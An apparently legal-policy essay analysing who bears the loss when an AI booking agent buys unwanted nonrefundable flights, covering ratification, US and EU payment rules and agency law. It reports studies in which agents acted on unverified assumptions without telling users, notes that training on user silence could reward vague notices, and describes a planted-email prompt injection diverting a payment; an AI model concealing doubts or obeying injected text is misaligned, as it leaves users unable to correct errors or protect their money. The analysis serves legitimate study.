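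The user's instruction needs to be shown with the ticket because an agent that misread the dates can't flag a mistake it hasn't detected. Ordinary software can still print "July 10 to 17" from her request next to the dates on the ticket.

Even a well-designed screen may not ensure that a user notices an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a set of three user studies from Microsoft Research, found that people reading the usual step-by-step record of an agent's work missed small errors with serious effects. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate. A court could reasonably infer from Dana's click that she knew the dates on the screen, even though she might have missed them.

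A diagram of the agent's workflow seems to help most when the mistake is visible in the steps themselves. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared such a diagram with a chat record. The diagram's advantage was clearer on two tasks where the error showed up in its structure than on others, such as one where the agent accepted a fictional place on a résumé as a real location in Europe. Booking the wrong weekend is like the résumé error, since every step of the booking looks normal.

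Reviewing also takes time. In *AgentGUI* (2026), a study with eight participants, a new log viewer cut the average time to answer a question about an agent's work from 145 seconds to 90. At that speed, answering one question about each of 34 actions would take Dana 51 minutes. Her attention is limited, as it is with permission prompts before an act, so she is more likely to press "Approve all" than to review each action. The software should therefore group routine actions and show anything nonrefundable or outside her rules separately.

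### Undo periods

An undo period gives the user time to reject an act before it causes a loss. Under the standard in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent may act on an assumption only if the agent has confirmed it, the user has settled it, or the agent tells the user about it while the act can still be undone.

In one task, agents were asked to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but a search displayed one matching reservation and gave the total as two. Across 16 such tasks, 36 earlier models acted on the visible record in 54% of runs. The newest Claude and GPT models looked up the second record and never acted.

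The researchers then told 13 of the earlier models that the action was reversible and gave them a tool to reverse it. Models that had held back became more willing to act, but they mostly didn't mention the doubt. Of the 12 that acted despite the second record, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. Being able to reverse an action is of little use to users who don't know there is anything to reverse. The newest models weren't tested this way, so they may behave better.

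The button can also be shown to the wrong person. In a simulated store, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the one making the request. When the search returned the second customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The customer who made the request can't ratify a change to someone else's account, and may not know about it.

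Telling the user afterward doesn't create authority for the original act, so it wouldn't satisfy Dana's rule about nonrefundable purchases.

### Correcting an error made with someone else's software

A separate rule lets people escape some mistakes they make themselves. It comes from section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* is one enacted version. The Act calls a program that can act without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent". An individual can cancel the effect of an error under these conditions:

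- The individual made the error while dealing with another person's electronic agent.
- That electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- On learning of the error, the individual promptly reports it and says that they didn't intend to be bound.
- The individual takes reasonable steps to return what they received, or destroys it if told to.
- The individual hasn't used it or benefited from it.

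Dana could use this rule if she typed "11 rooms" instead of "1 room" into a hotel's booking bot and the bot confirmed the order at once. A confirmation screen would normally defeat her claim, so merchants have a good reason to show one. They can't remove the rule by contract.

The rule probably doesn't help with the flights, because Dana's own AI agent made that error. It protects an individual who makes an error when dealing with the other side's software. The Act leaves most other errors to the contract and the general law of mistake.

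Another part of section 10 may be more useful for AI agents, because it covers errors by machines as well as people. If two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the result of an error the procedure would have caught. If an airline agreed to check travel dates against a signed record from Dana and then skipped the check, it might have to release her from the ticket.

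### Dana's five days

Suppose the hotel is booked for the right week, July 10 to 17, and the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours. On day 1, Dana gets a notice that her trip is booked for $4,300. On day 3, she opens the itinerary and sees the flight dates and refund terms. On day 5, she tells her agent and the airline that she is keeping the hotel but rejecting the flights.

| Day | The flights | The hotel |
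|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not ratified, because she doesn't know the dates or refund terms | Authorized from the start |
| 3 | Not ratified, because she knows the facts but has shown no assent | No change |
| 5 | Rejected | She keeps a booking that was already hers |

The airline's best argument is that she said nothing for two days after she opened the itinerary, although she knew everything that mattered. But two days is a short time to sort out a family trip, and nothing suggests that the airline relied on her silence. The answer would change if she had chosen seats or added a bag on day 3, because those acts make sense only for someone who means to take the flights. If she had told the airline that the flights were fine and it had turned down another buyer in response, section 4.08 could prevent her from denying that she had ratified the booking.

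Keeping the hotel doesn't ratify the flights. The hotel booking was within the agent's authority, so it needed no ratification. The all-or-nothing rule in California Civil Code *§ 2311* also applies to an "indivisible transaction", and Dana's two bookings are separate contracts even though they are for the same vacation. They have different sellers and prices, and she can cancel either without affecting the other.

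If a travel company had instead sold the flights and the hotel as a package for one price of $4,300, Dana would probably have to accept both or reject both. She also could not keep the flight home from a round-trip ticket and reject the flight out.

Dana has therefore not ratified the purchase. She may still be bound by it, because the airline can argue that the agent had apparent authority, but her objection preserves her claim against anyone responsible for the agent's mistake. Whether she can get a refund or a chargeback is a separate question.

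The 24-hour window closed on day 2, before she knew she needed it. A notice on day 1 with the dates and refund terms could have saved the whole $1,900.

### When acceptance widens authority

Accepting past acts can also change what an agent may do next. According to a Restatement comment that DeMott quotes, it matters whether the principal knew of similar earlier acts and went along with them. Suppose Dana's agent books a $60 airport shuttle on three trips without asking, and each time she sees the charge and takes the ride. Before the fourth trip, a human agent could reasonably conclude that she wants a shuttle. The agent would then have implied authority to book it and wouldn't need ratification.

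That authority covers only similar acts. Accepting three shuttle bookings doesn't authorize the agent to book a $600 limousine, and it doesn't cancel her rule about nonrefundable flights. If she once used a ticket for the wrong weekend because she couldn't return it, the agent shouldn't conclude that she prefers nonrefundable fares. A review screen could let her record the reason by choosing an option such as "I'm using this only because I can't cancel it."

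The comment also requires that she knew about the earlier acts. An AI agent often can't tell whether she did, and her silence is poor evidence that she did. If an agent made 100 purchases that users didn't want, they might open the notice for 60, spot the problem in 30 and object to 20. A training process that counted silence as approval would record the other 80 as successes, and the agent would learn to make more unwanted purchases.

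The count would be most misleading for the errors people are worst at noticing, such as a plausible booking on the wrong date. Training could also reward an agent for writing vague notices, since users complain less about what they can't see. A provider learning from users' reactions should rely on clear ones, such as a correction or a "Keep" click on a screen that showed the facts, and treat silence as missing data.

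After the third ride, the agent can ask Dana whether to book a shuttle on every trip, up to $60. If she says yes, it will have express authority with a clear limit, and she can withdraw that authority at any time.

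## Deciding who bears the loss from an unwanted payment

Dana told the airline on day 5 that she was rejecting the $1,900 flights. If the airline refuses a refund, she can dispute the charge with the bank that issued her card. Her chances depend heavily on how she paid, because credit cards, debit cards and bank transfers have different rules.

Those rules distinguish between whether a payment was verified, authorized or wanted. A thief who knows the passcode to Dana's phone can make a verified payment that she never authorized. If a fraudster talks her into sending money, she has authorized the payment but wouldn't have wanted it if she had known the truth. Payment law protects her strongly against the thief, less against the fraudster, and very little against a purchase that she simply didn't want.

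### Credit cards

The Truth in Lending Act limits a US cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. A charge is unauthorized if someone other than the cardholder makes it without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. In a lawsuit over the charge, the card issuer has to prove authorization.

Congress therefore built agency law into the credit card rule, and the words "apparent authority" weaken Dana's case. Her agent had no actual authority to buy the flights, but the airline didn't know about her refund rule.

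A federal appeals court dealt with a human agent in the same position in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). Towers let the chief pilot of its leased jet use its credit card to buy fuel. He charged about $89,000 in fuel for charter flights, and Towers said it had never allowed him to use the card for those. The court held Towers liable because it had chosen to give him the card and the fuel sellers had no reason to distinguish one flight from another. It would have decided differently if he had stolen the card.

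The official commentary on Regulation Z, which implements the Act, has a similar rule. If a cardholder lets a relative or coworker use the card and that person goes beyond what she allowed, the cardholder owes the money unless she had already told the issuer that the person could no longer use it.

Failing to read statements can also create apparent authority. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), an employee fraudulently obtained cards on her employer's account. The same appeals court held that the employer's failure to examine its monthly statements gave her apparent authority for later charges. A user who ignores an AI agent's small mistaken purchases for a year might face the same argument.

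Dana could instead report a billing error, which covers goods or services that a merchant didn't deliver as agreed. That would help if the airline had canceled the flight, but it is offering the seats her agent ordered.

### Debit cards and consumer transfers

Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumer bank accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explains that a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. Apparent authority isn't part of this test, and its absence seems to favor Dana.

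An exception removes most of that advantage. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", meaning a card, code or other way of getting into the account. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even when that person does more than the consumer allowed.

Suppose a thief steals Dana's debit card and buys a $1,900 ticket. Under the regulation *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR), she owes at most $50 if she tells her bank within two business days of learning of the theft. If she reports it later, she could owe up to $500. She could owe more if she leaves the charge unreported for over 60 days after the bank sends the statement and further losses follow. But if she lends the card to an assistant who buys the wrong ticket, she owes the full $1,900.

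The exception stops applying once she tells the bank that the assistant may no longer make transfers. Telling only the assistant would end his actual authority, but she would still be liable to the bank if he kept making transfers.

Under Regulation E, a customer's carelessness doesn't increase her liability. According to the CFPB, a bank can't make her bear more of the loss because she wrote her PIN on her card. If a fraudster tricks her into revealing a login code, she hasn't "furnished" it. The regulation can therefore protect a customer whose card is stolen with the PIN written on it better than one who carefully chooses an assistant and lends him her card.

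### Whether the AI agent is a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization. An AI agent is neither, but the company that provides it is an organization. This leaves a court with at least two ways to classify the $1,900 purchase:

- **The agent is Dana's tool.** Dana then made the transfer herself, using software, so nobody "other than the consumer" initiated it.
- **The provider made the transfer.** Dana gave the provider her card details, so the exception for people who receive an access device applies.

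Dana loses under both. In the Amazon case, the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool, but it was interpreting a hacking law, and a court could read Regulation E differently.

A user has a better case if he never gave the agent a way to pay. When Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find cheap eggs, he logged it in to grocery services and forgot that they held his credit card. If the saved card had been a debit card, he could have argued that he gave Operator access to a store's search page, not an access device for his bank account. The bank would reply that by logging Operator in, he also gave it access to the card.

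In a prompt injection attack, a planted email might make Dana's agent send $1,900 to an attacker. The CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorized when a fraudster hacks a consumer's phone and uses her mobile wallet, even though she willingly gave the wallet provider her card details. Taking control of an agent with planted text is similar, but the attacker never obtains Dana's card or password, and the bank could argue that the transfer came from the agent she had chosen. Dana's claim would be stronger than in the case of the flights because a fraudster caused the payment, but the regulation doesn't clearly resolve it.

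### When a business authorized nothing

Different rules apply to wires and other bank transfers by businesses. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted, lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure for checking payment orders. Under section 4A-202, an order that passes the procedure can bind the customer "whether or not authorized".

The procedure must be a commercially reasonable way to prevent unauthorized orders. A judge decides this by looking at the customer's circumstances and wishes, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The bank must also prove that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any limits the customer set in writing.

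The official comment to Article 4A explains that ordinary agency law is of little help when a bank sees only a message on a screen. The bank can't tell who typed the message, so it can't assess that person's authority. Airlines and shops now face the same problem when an AI agent places an order.

Suppose a design firm lets an AI agent pay its suppliers and gives it the password and code generator that the bank requires. The agent acts on a forged invoice and wires $60,000 to a criminal. If the bank's procedure was reasonable and the bank followed it, the firm probably bears the loss, even though nobody there approved the payment.

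Under Section 4A-203, the firm can still recover the money from the bank if it proves that the order wasn't caused, directly or indirectly, by anyone it had entrusted with payment duties, anyone who gained access to its payment equipment, or anyone who got information for breaching the security procedure from a source it controlled. If a human bookkeeper had caused the order, this proof would fail because the firm had entrusted the bookkeeper with payment duties.

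If an AI agent made the payment, the firm could argue that software is not a person, and that the criminal only sent an invoice and never entered the firm's systems. The bank could answer that the firm entrusted payments to the agent's provider, or to the employee who set the agent up. The bank's answer fits the purpose of the rule, which is to make a business bear losses that arise inside it, but the section's drafters didn't have AI agents in mind.

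The firm would do better to give the bank a written instruction not to pay new suppliers without a phone call. Under section 4A-202, the bank generally has to follow that instruction. The same words in a prompt to the AI agent wouldn't affect the bank.

### What a European bank has to prove

In the European Union, the Payment Services Directive of 2015 treats a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it. If a customer denies consenting, article 72 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical failure affected it. Even then, a record that a card or banking app was used does not necessarily prove that the customer authorized the payment.

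Under the American rule, section 4A-202, a successful security check can count as a business's authorization. The European rule treats the check as evidence that may not be enough to prove the payment was authorized. If it was unauthorized, the European rule usually requires the bank to refund it by the end of the next business day.

A customer can lose this protection if she commits fraud, or if she fails, intentionally or through gross negligence, to keep her login details safe. A bank might argue that Dana did the latter when she gave her password to an AI agent, but it would have to provide evidence.

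Licensed companies can start payments for customers without this risk, through a service called payment initiation. If a customer disputes such a payment as unauthorized, her bank refunds her first. The company that started the payment must then prove that its part of the process worked, and must compensate the bank if the company was responsible. An AI agent's provider could fit into this system if it had the license.

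The European rule protects Dana much less if she approved the fare. For most online payments, the bank must check two factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and link the approval to a specific amount and payee. If she scanned her face to pay the airline €1,900, she consented to that payment, even if the ticket was for the wrong weekend.

The European Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on November 27, 2025 to replace the 2015 directive with the Payment Services Regulation. The agreement includes a transition period, so the directive still governs purchases made in 2026. The new rules add a refund for customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, but it would not cover a purchase an agent made by mistake without such deception.

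### A payment induced by deceit

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Philipp v. Barclays Bank* (2023) shows how little a deceived customer can sometimes recover. In 2018, fraudsters convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that they were helping an official investigation and needed to move their savings to safety. She sent £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates in two payments. She gave the instructions in person at Barclays branches and confirmed them when the bank phoned her.

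She sued Barclays for carrying out her instructions, relying on earlier cases in which a bank had a duty to hold off and inquire when it had reason to suspect fraud. The Supreme Court held that this duty didn't apply, because a bank must carry out a clear instruction from its customer and isn't responsible for judging whether the payment is wise. The court let her continue only with a claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to get the money back.

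The court explained the earlier cases through agency law. In those cases, an agent such as a company director used his power over an account to steal from the company. A bank that has reason to suspect such an agent lacks authority must check before paying.

An AI agent that exceeds its instructions is more like the dishonest director than Mrs. Philipp, because the principal never decided to make the payment. A British bank could therefore have a duty to ask the customer if it knew the order came from software and saw a new payee and an unusually large amount. But a $1,900 airline ticket would give the bank no reason for suspicion. If Dana approved a payment because her agent told her the wrong dates, she would be in Mrs. Philipp's position, although nobody had meant to deceive her.

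Since October 2024, payment companies in Britain have had to reimburse most consumers who fall for such scams, up to £85,000, although the definition of an authorized payment hasn't changed. The sender's and recipient's companies split the cost. The scheme covers only payments within the UK, so it wouldn't have helped Mrs. Philipp.

### The $1,900 fare under three sets of rules

Suppose that Dana had given the agent's provider her card details and that the agent paid the airline without asking her.

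| | US credit card | US debit card | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Did the agent have actual, implied or apparent authority? | Did Dana give someone the means to pay? | Did Dana consent to this payment? |
| Who must prove what | The issuer must prove authorization | The bank must prove authorization | The bank must prove authentication, and may need more to prove consent |
| Likely result | Dana pays $1,900 | Dana pays $1,900 | Dana has a fair chance of a refund |
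| Point of doubt | Whether the airline could reasonably rely on an order from software | Whether the provider is a "person" to whom Dana gave her card | Whether letting the agent shop counts as consent to what it buys |

The European result is the least certain. The bank could argue that Dana consented in advance by giving the agent her card, and national courts may apply their own agency law to decide whether that consent covers a fare she had ruled out. She has no chance of a refund if she approved the fare on her phone.

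European law also offers refunds for some authorized payments. A customer has eight weeks to ask for her money back if a merchant takes more than she could reasonably have expected and she hadn't approved the exact amount. That might help someone whose agent paid $31 for eggs, but not Dana, because $1,900 was an ordinary price for the flights.

Dana would also lose her dispute under any of these rules if she used the ticket, because using it would be a benefit under the American rules and could count as ratification.

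Even if she wins a refund from the bank, the airline could still sue her for the fare on the ground of apparent authority, because a refund reverses the payment but doesn't cancel the contract. Few airlines would sue over one ticket, particularly if they could resell the seat, but a hotel might over a $20,000 wedding booking.

### The terms of ChatGPT Wallet

ChatGPT Wallet prevents the situation in the table by requiring Dana's approval. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, total and card, then scans her face or fingerprint, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). This creates a record of what she authorized. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.

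The approval protects her from surprise purchases but weakens her position in a later dispute. She scanned her face to approve the $1,900 fare, so she can hardly tell her bank that someone else made the payment. OpenAI preserves existing card protections for "eligible disputes", such as a defective item, and businesses keep control of returns, but neither clearly helps her if she has a valid ticket for the wrong weekend.

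OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on the day the wallet launched, make users responsible for what their agents do and for transactions made on the users' behalf. The terms also require users to set appropriate limits, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. Separate terms also apply to the wallet.

OpenAI might still have duties under Regulation E if a user pays by debit card. The CFPB counts a company that doesn't hold the customer's account as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. It gives a mobile wallet as an example. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't issue an access device, because the card network issues the token. If OpenAI did qualify, it would have to investigate reported errors itself, and its terms couldn't remove that duty.

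### Who wants whom to pay

Banks have been moving the risk to customers. Wells Fargo's new terms for personal and business banking took effect on November 24, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* that the terms treat an AI agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna* that several of the largest US banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

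The effect of such a clause depends on the payment. If Dana gave her agent the login and it bought the wrong flights, Regulation E would probably make her liable anyway. If she had already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments, the clause would take away a right that the regulation gives her, which the CFPB states no agreement can do. A bank also can't use its terms with a business customer to avoid the main conditions of section 4A-202.

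Banks can offer more protection than the law requires. American Express is the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI agents, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*. Mastercard's Sherri Haymond said at the wallet's launch that an agent's purchase should "strengthen, not bypass" the trust in payments, but that statement doesn't specify who pays for a bad choice.

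The Consumer Bankers Association, the banks' trade group, sees possible gaps in the federal laws on debit and credit payments. In *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI, Consumer Payments*, it favors early cooperation between industry and policymakers and doesn't call for immediate new regulation. That position suits banks, since the current rules leave customers with much of the loss from agents' mistakes.

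Some officials disagree. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of New York's financial regulator, wants to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows (Pizzolato, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*, 2026). California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

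Consumer groups have mostly campaigned about scams. The National Consumer Law Center and others backed a 2024 bill in Congress that would have extended Regulation E's protection to payments induced by fraud and split the cost between the two banks involved. The bill would have helped someone like Mrs. Philipp, but no fraudster caused the mistake Dana's agent made.

### Making the cheapest preventer pay

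Wagman points out that when an agent spends within its limits but against its instructions, no rule determines whether the loss falls on the user, the agent's provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment company. She wants a rule in place before disputes arise, and suggests assigning the loss to whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accident law in the 1960s and 1970s, arguing that making that party pay gives it a reason to take the precaution.

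Suppose an agent books the wrong dates once in every 1,000 trips and each mistake costs $1,900, so the expected loss is $1.90 per trip. At that error rate, it is worth the provider's while to run a program that compares the dates in the user's request with those on the ticket, since the program might cost 5 cents per trip and prevent 80% of the mistakes, saving $1.52. If Dana checks the dates herself, she prevents 90% of the mistakes, saving $1.71, but the check isn't worth making because it takes $2 worth of her time.

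If the provider also paid for the mistakes its check missed, it would spend another 38 cents per trip. It could cover both costs by adding 43 cents to the price of each booking. If users bore the loss instead, 999 of them would pay nothing and one would lose $1,900.

The answer changes if the agent is less reliable. If it made one mistake in every 100 trips, the expected loss after the provider's check would be $3.80. If Dana were just as good at catching the remaining mistakes, her check would reduce that loss by $3.42 and take $2 of her time, so both checks would be worthwhile. But she would have too little reason to check if the provider had to bear the whole loss.

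The cheapest preventer also depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who could probably have prevented it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| The agent misread clear dates | The agent's provider |
| Dana typed the wrong dates | Dana |
| The airline ignored a refund condition in a signed mandate | The airline |
| The bank accepted a payment after Dana had told it to block the agent | The bank |
| The airline's page falsely described the fare as refundable | The airline |

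A bank is rarely the party that can most easily prevent a bad choice, because it sees the price and the merchant but not the user's instruction to the agent. That is a good reason not to leave the final loss with the bank, but it does little to justify leaving it with Dana, who may be unable to find out whether the provider or the airline was at fault. Under the European rule for payment initiation, the bank refunds the customer quickly, then recovers the money from the company responsible.

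Wagman cites the card industry's switch to chips as a precedent. The card networks made whichever party had not adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops a strong reason to buy new card readers. That rule was easy to apply because anyone could see whether a shop had a chip reader. Deciding whether an agent reasonably interpreted "near the beach" would take a long argument, and settling the dispute could cost more than the hotel room did.

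A rule for AI agents would therefore work best if it depended on safeguards that a reviewer can check. A provider could bear the loss if it never showed the user the dates and refund terms, and a merchant could bear it if it ignored a limit it had received. If both had followed these safeguards and Dana had approved the correct details, she would bear the loss. This rule would leave some bad choices uncompensated, but it would cover a booking for the wrong weekend.

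The industry is unlikely to agree on such a rule by itself. Wagman argues that private standards are weak on liability because every company involved would prefer that someone else bear the loss. OpenAI's and Wells Fargo's terms fit that pattern by putting responsibility on the user.

Even under a good rule, no one can collect money from a provider that has none. A user who runs a free model on her own computer may have no provider to pursue, and a small company could go bankrupt after one widespread error. Regulators could require providers that handle payments to carry insurance, as many places require of drivers, although that would make it harder for small companies to compete.

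Users could also abuse a generous refund rule. If the fare fell to $1,200 after the booking, Dana could save $700 by pretending the agent had chosen the wrong weekend. The provider usually stores her original request, which would expose the lie. If the provider can't produce that record, it should lose the dispute, because keeping a few lines of text costs almost nothing.

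## Where the comparison with a human agent fails

Taken literally, American agency law doesn't apply to Dana's AI agent. Under section 1.04 of the Restatement, only a person can be a principal or an agent. "Person" covers individuals, governments, and organizations or other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations, but not computer programs. The official comment describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, the legal consequences are the same as for any other instrument, even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated the malfunction.

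Kleinberger takes the same view and considers "electronic agent", the statutory term for such programs, "oxymoronic" in agency law.

Classifying software as an instrument rather than an agent can be worse for its user, because an instrument has no authority to exceed. Suppose Dana's AI agent misreads a page and orders an economy ticket for $19,000. If a human assistant had done this, she could argue that he had no authority to spend so much and that no airline could reasonably think he did. If the law treats the software as an instrument, the order looks more like her own typing error, and she would have to rely on the narrower law of mistake.

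Samir Chopra and Laurence White use this point to argue for the opposite classification in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They would let programs be legal agents, so that an act outside a program's authority wouldn't automatically bind its user. They think the law could do this without first making programs legal persons. Roman law, for example, gave enslaved people no legal personality but let them make contracts that bound their owners. But Chopra and White expect the law to accept some form of personhood for programs as the programs become more independent.

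Kleinberger considers "Is X an agent of Y?" a bad question unless it specifies a legal consequence, so the answer need not be all-or-nothing. A court could use agency law to decide whether the airline can hold Dana to a ticket, and other law to decide whom she can sue over it.

### Consent

Desai and Riedl point out that software can't give the consent section 1.01 requires from an agent, so the section can't explain why a program would owe its user anything.

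The gap matters less to the airline, because its claim against Dana rests on her conduct and its own reasonable belief. Under section 2.03, an agent "or other actor" can have apparent authority, so a court that counted a program as an actor could apply the rule without asking whether the program had agreed to anything.

Dana's own claims are harder to adapt. A human assistant who agrees to act for her takes on duties of loyalty, care and obedience. If her software agreed to nothing, someone who did agree must owe her those duties, and the obvious candidate is the provider that accepted her as a customer.

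### Reasonable belief

Actual authority depends on what the agent "reasonably believes" the principal wants. A judge can ask a human assistant what he believed and decide whether he is telling the truth. In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt describes the question of what an AI agent knows as an open scientific problem. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text may not reflect how they decided.

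Courts could ask only whether a reasonable person with the same instructions and information would have thought that Dana wanted the purchase, regardless of what the agent believed. By that test, the nonrefundable flights would still be unauthorized.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin defend this approach for AI more generally in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They would apply objective standards to what programs do, or presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. The people who design, deploy or use the programs would be liable. Desai and Riedl worry that describing programs as having intentions leads readers to credit software with human abilities, though they acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin's main concern is which people should be responsible.

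An outside standard must also specify which information counts. Dana's agent may be able to search ten years of her email, including a message telling her sister about a work deadline that July. A human assistant probably wouldn't have read that message, but the agent could find it in seconds. A sensible rule would count everything the agent read, plus whatever a careful assistant with the same tools would have looked up before an act of that size. A $15 shuttle ticket might require no search, but $1,900 nonrefundable flights would justify checking her calendar.

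The standard could also reflect the provider's advertising. Under Section 8.08, agents who claim special skills are held to a higher standard of care. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on the website of the legal scholar Inyoung Cheong, argues that a provider claims such skills when it markets its agent for complex tasks. A court could be stricter about mistakes in comparing two dates, which software does easily, than in judging which hotel a three-year-old would enjoy.

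### Whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose state of mind matters when two programs trade with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there using its own software. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut off the outside price data that its system used to create orders. That left too few orders for B2C2's program to calculate a price for ether, so it used a preset price of 10 bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate.

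The shortage also made Quoine's platform treat some customers' accounts as holding too little to cover their loans, so it automatically bought ether for them at B2C2's price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void because of the buyers' mistake, which depended partly on whether B2C2 had known about it. Nobody at B2C2 had been watching. The majority held that when a program always follows fixed rules, the relevant knowledge is its programmer's, so they asked what he knew from the time he wrote the program until it made the trades. He had set the price to protect B2C2 when market data ran short. The majority found no sign that he meant to exploit someone else's mistake, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

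Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's rule works poorly for an AI agent built on a language model because no programmer sets its choices in advance. Suppose an airline accidentally lists a $1,900 ticket for $19. Dana's agent writes in its log that the fare is "probably an error" and buys the ticket while she is asleep. No programmer thought about that fare, so a court applying the majority's rule might find that nobody knew about the mistake. If a human assistant had noticed it, the law would usually treat Dana as knowing too.

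A court could treat the log as the agent's knowledge, but providers would then have a reason to make their agents log less. Mance's test avoids that problem because it depends on how the fare would look to a reasonable buyer. For AI agents, that test would be a better replacement for the programmer's knowledge than the log.

### A provider that profits from the agent's choice

A human agent must not secretly profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal or misuse her confidential information. AI agents show only limited signs of pursuing their own interests, according to Kolt, but the companies that build the leading ones are for-profit businesses.

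Suppose two hotels suit Dana equally well. One costs $2,250 and pays the provider a 2% commission, or $45. The other costs $2,400 and pays 12%, or $288. If her AI agent chooses the second hotel, the provider earns $243 more and Dana pays $150 more. A human travel agent who took a secret commission would normally have to hand it over to her. Her AI agent receives no money, and it may not see the commission at all, because the provider can build a preference for the second hotel into the search results.

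The same provider might also serve both sides. Kolt gives the example of a company that developed and runs both the customer's agent and the seller's agent in a negotiation. If Dana's agent will pay up to $2,400 and the hotel's agent will accept $2,100, the provider could know both figures before bargaining starts. Section 8.03 bars a human agent from acting for the other side in a deal unless the principal consents.

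*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that an AI agent can't give any user undivided loyalty, because the companies that train, host and adapt the model all influence what it does. The paper imagines LitAI, a literary agency whose AI agents pitch new authors' books to publishers. LitAI might steer the agents toward its partner publishers, even when another publisher would offer the author a better deal.

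The argument is convincing for business preferences like these, but less so for safety rules. If a provider forbids its agents to commit fraud, a user who wants help with fraud can't fairly accuse the agent of disloyalty, because human agents don't have to obey unlawful instructions either.

Desai and Riedl find that computer science's theory of agents lacks rules on loyalty and conflicts of interest, and want developers to include such rules in alignment training. This training could help with unintended conflicts, but it is a weak safeguard against hidden commissions because the company that earns the commission also controls the training. Kolt discusses a stricter option, which is to presume the agent disloyal until someone shows how its choice served the user.

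The duty of loyalty can be adapted by applying it to the provider, but the provider's terms of service could then remove much of it. US courts generally let people narrow these duties by contract, and few users can negotiate the terms. Legislatures have given some human professionals duties that contracts can't waive. Most of the work AI agents do has no such protection, so Dana would need a new statute to be sure of having it.

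### Treating the provider as the agent

A federal court in California has allowed a claim to proceed that a software company acted as its customers' agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening software and been rejected every time. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that it wasn't his employer and only supplied tools.

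In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to the complaint, employers had handed Workday a job that people traditionally do, rejecting some applicants and recommending others. Lin distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet or an email program, which an employer might use to sort applicants but takes no part in the decision. She thought laws against discrimination should not treat decisions by software differently from decisions by people.

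The ruling decided only whether Mobley's allegations were sufficient, and it interpreted "agent" in federal employment laws. It is still useful for distinguishing a provider whose hosted service chooses and books Dana's hotel, which is doing a travel agent's work, from a company whose free model she downloads and runs on her own computer, which is closer to a maker of spreadsheet software.

The provider would probably point to terms stating that it isn't her agent. As Kleinberger explains, such terms can be evidence of what the parties agreed to, but they don't settle the question, because courts look at the actual relationship.

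The provider could also argue that Dana lacks the control a principal must have over an agent, because she can't decide how the company trains its model. But she can change the dates or cancel the errand, and a travel agency acts for its clients even though they have no say over how it trains its staff.

*Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that, if agency law applies, the only plausible agent is the provider, which would be fully responsible for what its software does. The paper rejects treating the software as the provider's subagent, because a subagent must answer to the principal and put her interests ahead of the provider's.

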